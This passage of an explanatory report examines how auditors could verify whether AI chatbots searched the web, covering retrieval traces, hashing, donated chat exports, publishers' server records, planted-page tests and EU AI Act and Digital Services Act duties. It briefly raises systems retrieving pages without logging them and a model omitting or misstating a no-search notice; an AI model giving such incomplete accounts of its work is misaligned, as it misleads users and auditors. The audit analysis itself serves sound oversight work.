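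Providers might also object that a trace would expose trade secrets. That is plausible for relevance scores, which could help a competitor copy a ranking system, but a provider could show those to an auditor in confidence. Secrecy is harder to defend for a list of addresses, since Anthropic and xAI return one by default and OpenAI returns one on request.

The storage needed depends on what the provider keeps. A hash and a score take up about 100 bytes per page, so the entries for ten pages would need about a kilobyte. The text of ten 5,000-character news articles would need about 50 kilobytes. Recording that no search took place takes almost no space.

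The scheme that Strauss and colleagues describe identifies a web page by a hash of its address, which stays the same when the page's text changes. If company X's leadership page named Adler in August and names Brandt in December, both versions have the same identifier. They point out that hashes allow later verification without revealing copyrighted text, but a hash of an address verifies only the address. A hash of the text would show whether a saved copy was the version the model read. Somebody would still have to keep an exact copy, because changing a single character produces a different hash. OpenTelemetry recommends storing long content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

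The most serious objection to a standard trace is that providers write their own logs. A standard format doesn't guarantee that a record is complete, and a provider that trims its log today could trim a standard trace too. Publishing a hash of each record when the model answers would make later changes detectable, but it wouldn't reveal what the provider had left out from the start.

Providers may still have commercial reasons to be open. Strauss and colleagues argue that customers in law, medicine and finance increasingly require proof of an answer's source, so providers with better records could charge more. They also expect some providers to hold back without protection from liability. Even a provider with reason to disclose might leave out searches that embarrass it, so an auditor needs some evidence that the provider doesn't control.

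### Evidence from users, publishers and testers

An auditor can study real conversations without a provider's cooperation by asking users for them. Amani and colleagues did this with exports that users had obtained under European data protection law. Unlike the Search Arena data, the exports came from the consumer apps. They included the users' prompts, the models' queries, the search results and the cited addresses.

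Donation is limited, though, to people willing to share their chat histories, and more than half of these donors used ChatGPT. Amani and colleagues can't release the conversations, so they published their code with mock data. Other researchers would have to recruit their own donors to check the results. More importantly, the provider still produces the export. The donated conversations contained 844,968 pairs of prompts and answers, of which 48,703 involved a logged web search. The exports alone can't show how many of the other 796,265 involved retrieval that the provider didn't disclose.

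Publishers' server records don't depend on the AI provider's honesty, but saved copies and unexplained visits limit what they can show on their own.

Donated conversations and publishers' server records would be more useful together, because an auditor needs both to compare the time of a question with the times of website visits. If several donated answers had empty logs, but the provider's software fetched a relevant, rarely visited article within seconds of each question, the auditor would have good evidence of undisclosed retrieval. A single match could be a coincidence, especially for a popular article that software visits all day.

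Outside testers can prove that a system retrieves pages without logging them, for instance by using planted pages. Neither donations nor server records can easily prove this alone. A test can't reconstruct an earlier conversation, so testing is best for checking whether a provider's logs are generally trustworthy. Donations show how often real users get answers with empty logs, and server records can sometimes help explain a particular one of those answers.

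### What EU law requires

In early December 2026, neither the EU AI Act's rule on logs nor the Digital Services Act's special duties for very large search engines required ChatGPT to log each retrieval or to tell users when it had answered without searching.

The AI Act's rule on logs, Article 12, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*). A general chatbot would have to comply only if it counted as high-risk. The rule doesn't apply yet and will take effect on December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

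It isn't clear how detailed those logs will have to be. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't be enough where people and high-risk systems work together. A rule that requires a system to record events doesn't necessarily require it to list every page it read.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, is more relevant to chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to elections and fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in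 *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also list independent audits, transparency reports and access to data for researchers. Auditors might ask how ChatGPT decides when to search, but none of these duties requires a retrieval log for every answer.

It is also unclear whether the duties cover answers from memory. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that, under the Act's definition, a search engine must let people search, at least in theory, the entire web. A model that answers from its weights doesn't search any of it. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service can qualify even if it writes answers instead of listing links, but this argument doesn't address answers written without a search. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts "including by searching the web".

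Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they say it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway. If the Commission rejected that view, OpenAI's duties might be clearest for answers that already come with links and weakest for those with no sources to check.

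Access to data may help researchers sooner than any rule on logs. Under Article 40 of the Act, vetted researchers can request a company's data to study systemic risks. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Once the duties apply to ChatGPT, a researcher could ask OpenAI how often it answers questions about an election without searching. Unvetted researchers can get only what is publicly accessible on the interface, which is unlikely to include internal records of an answer given without a search. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports from a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Article 40 is helpful but not perfect.

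Rules outside the EU may differ. Strauss and colleagues, for example, think forthcoming disclosure rules in California would require auditable data of this kind.

A provider could tell users when a model hasn't searched, even if no law requires it. The software that carries out search calls could add a line below the answer, such as "No web search. Training data end in May 2026". This would be more reliable than having the model write the notice, because the model might omit it or misstate the date. The notice would also have to mention any other outside sources, such as saved user memory, or readers might wrongly conclude that the answer came from training alone.
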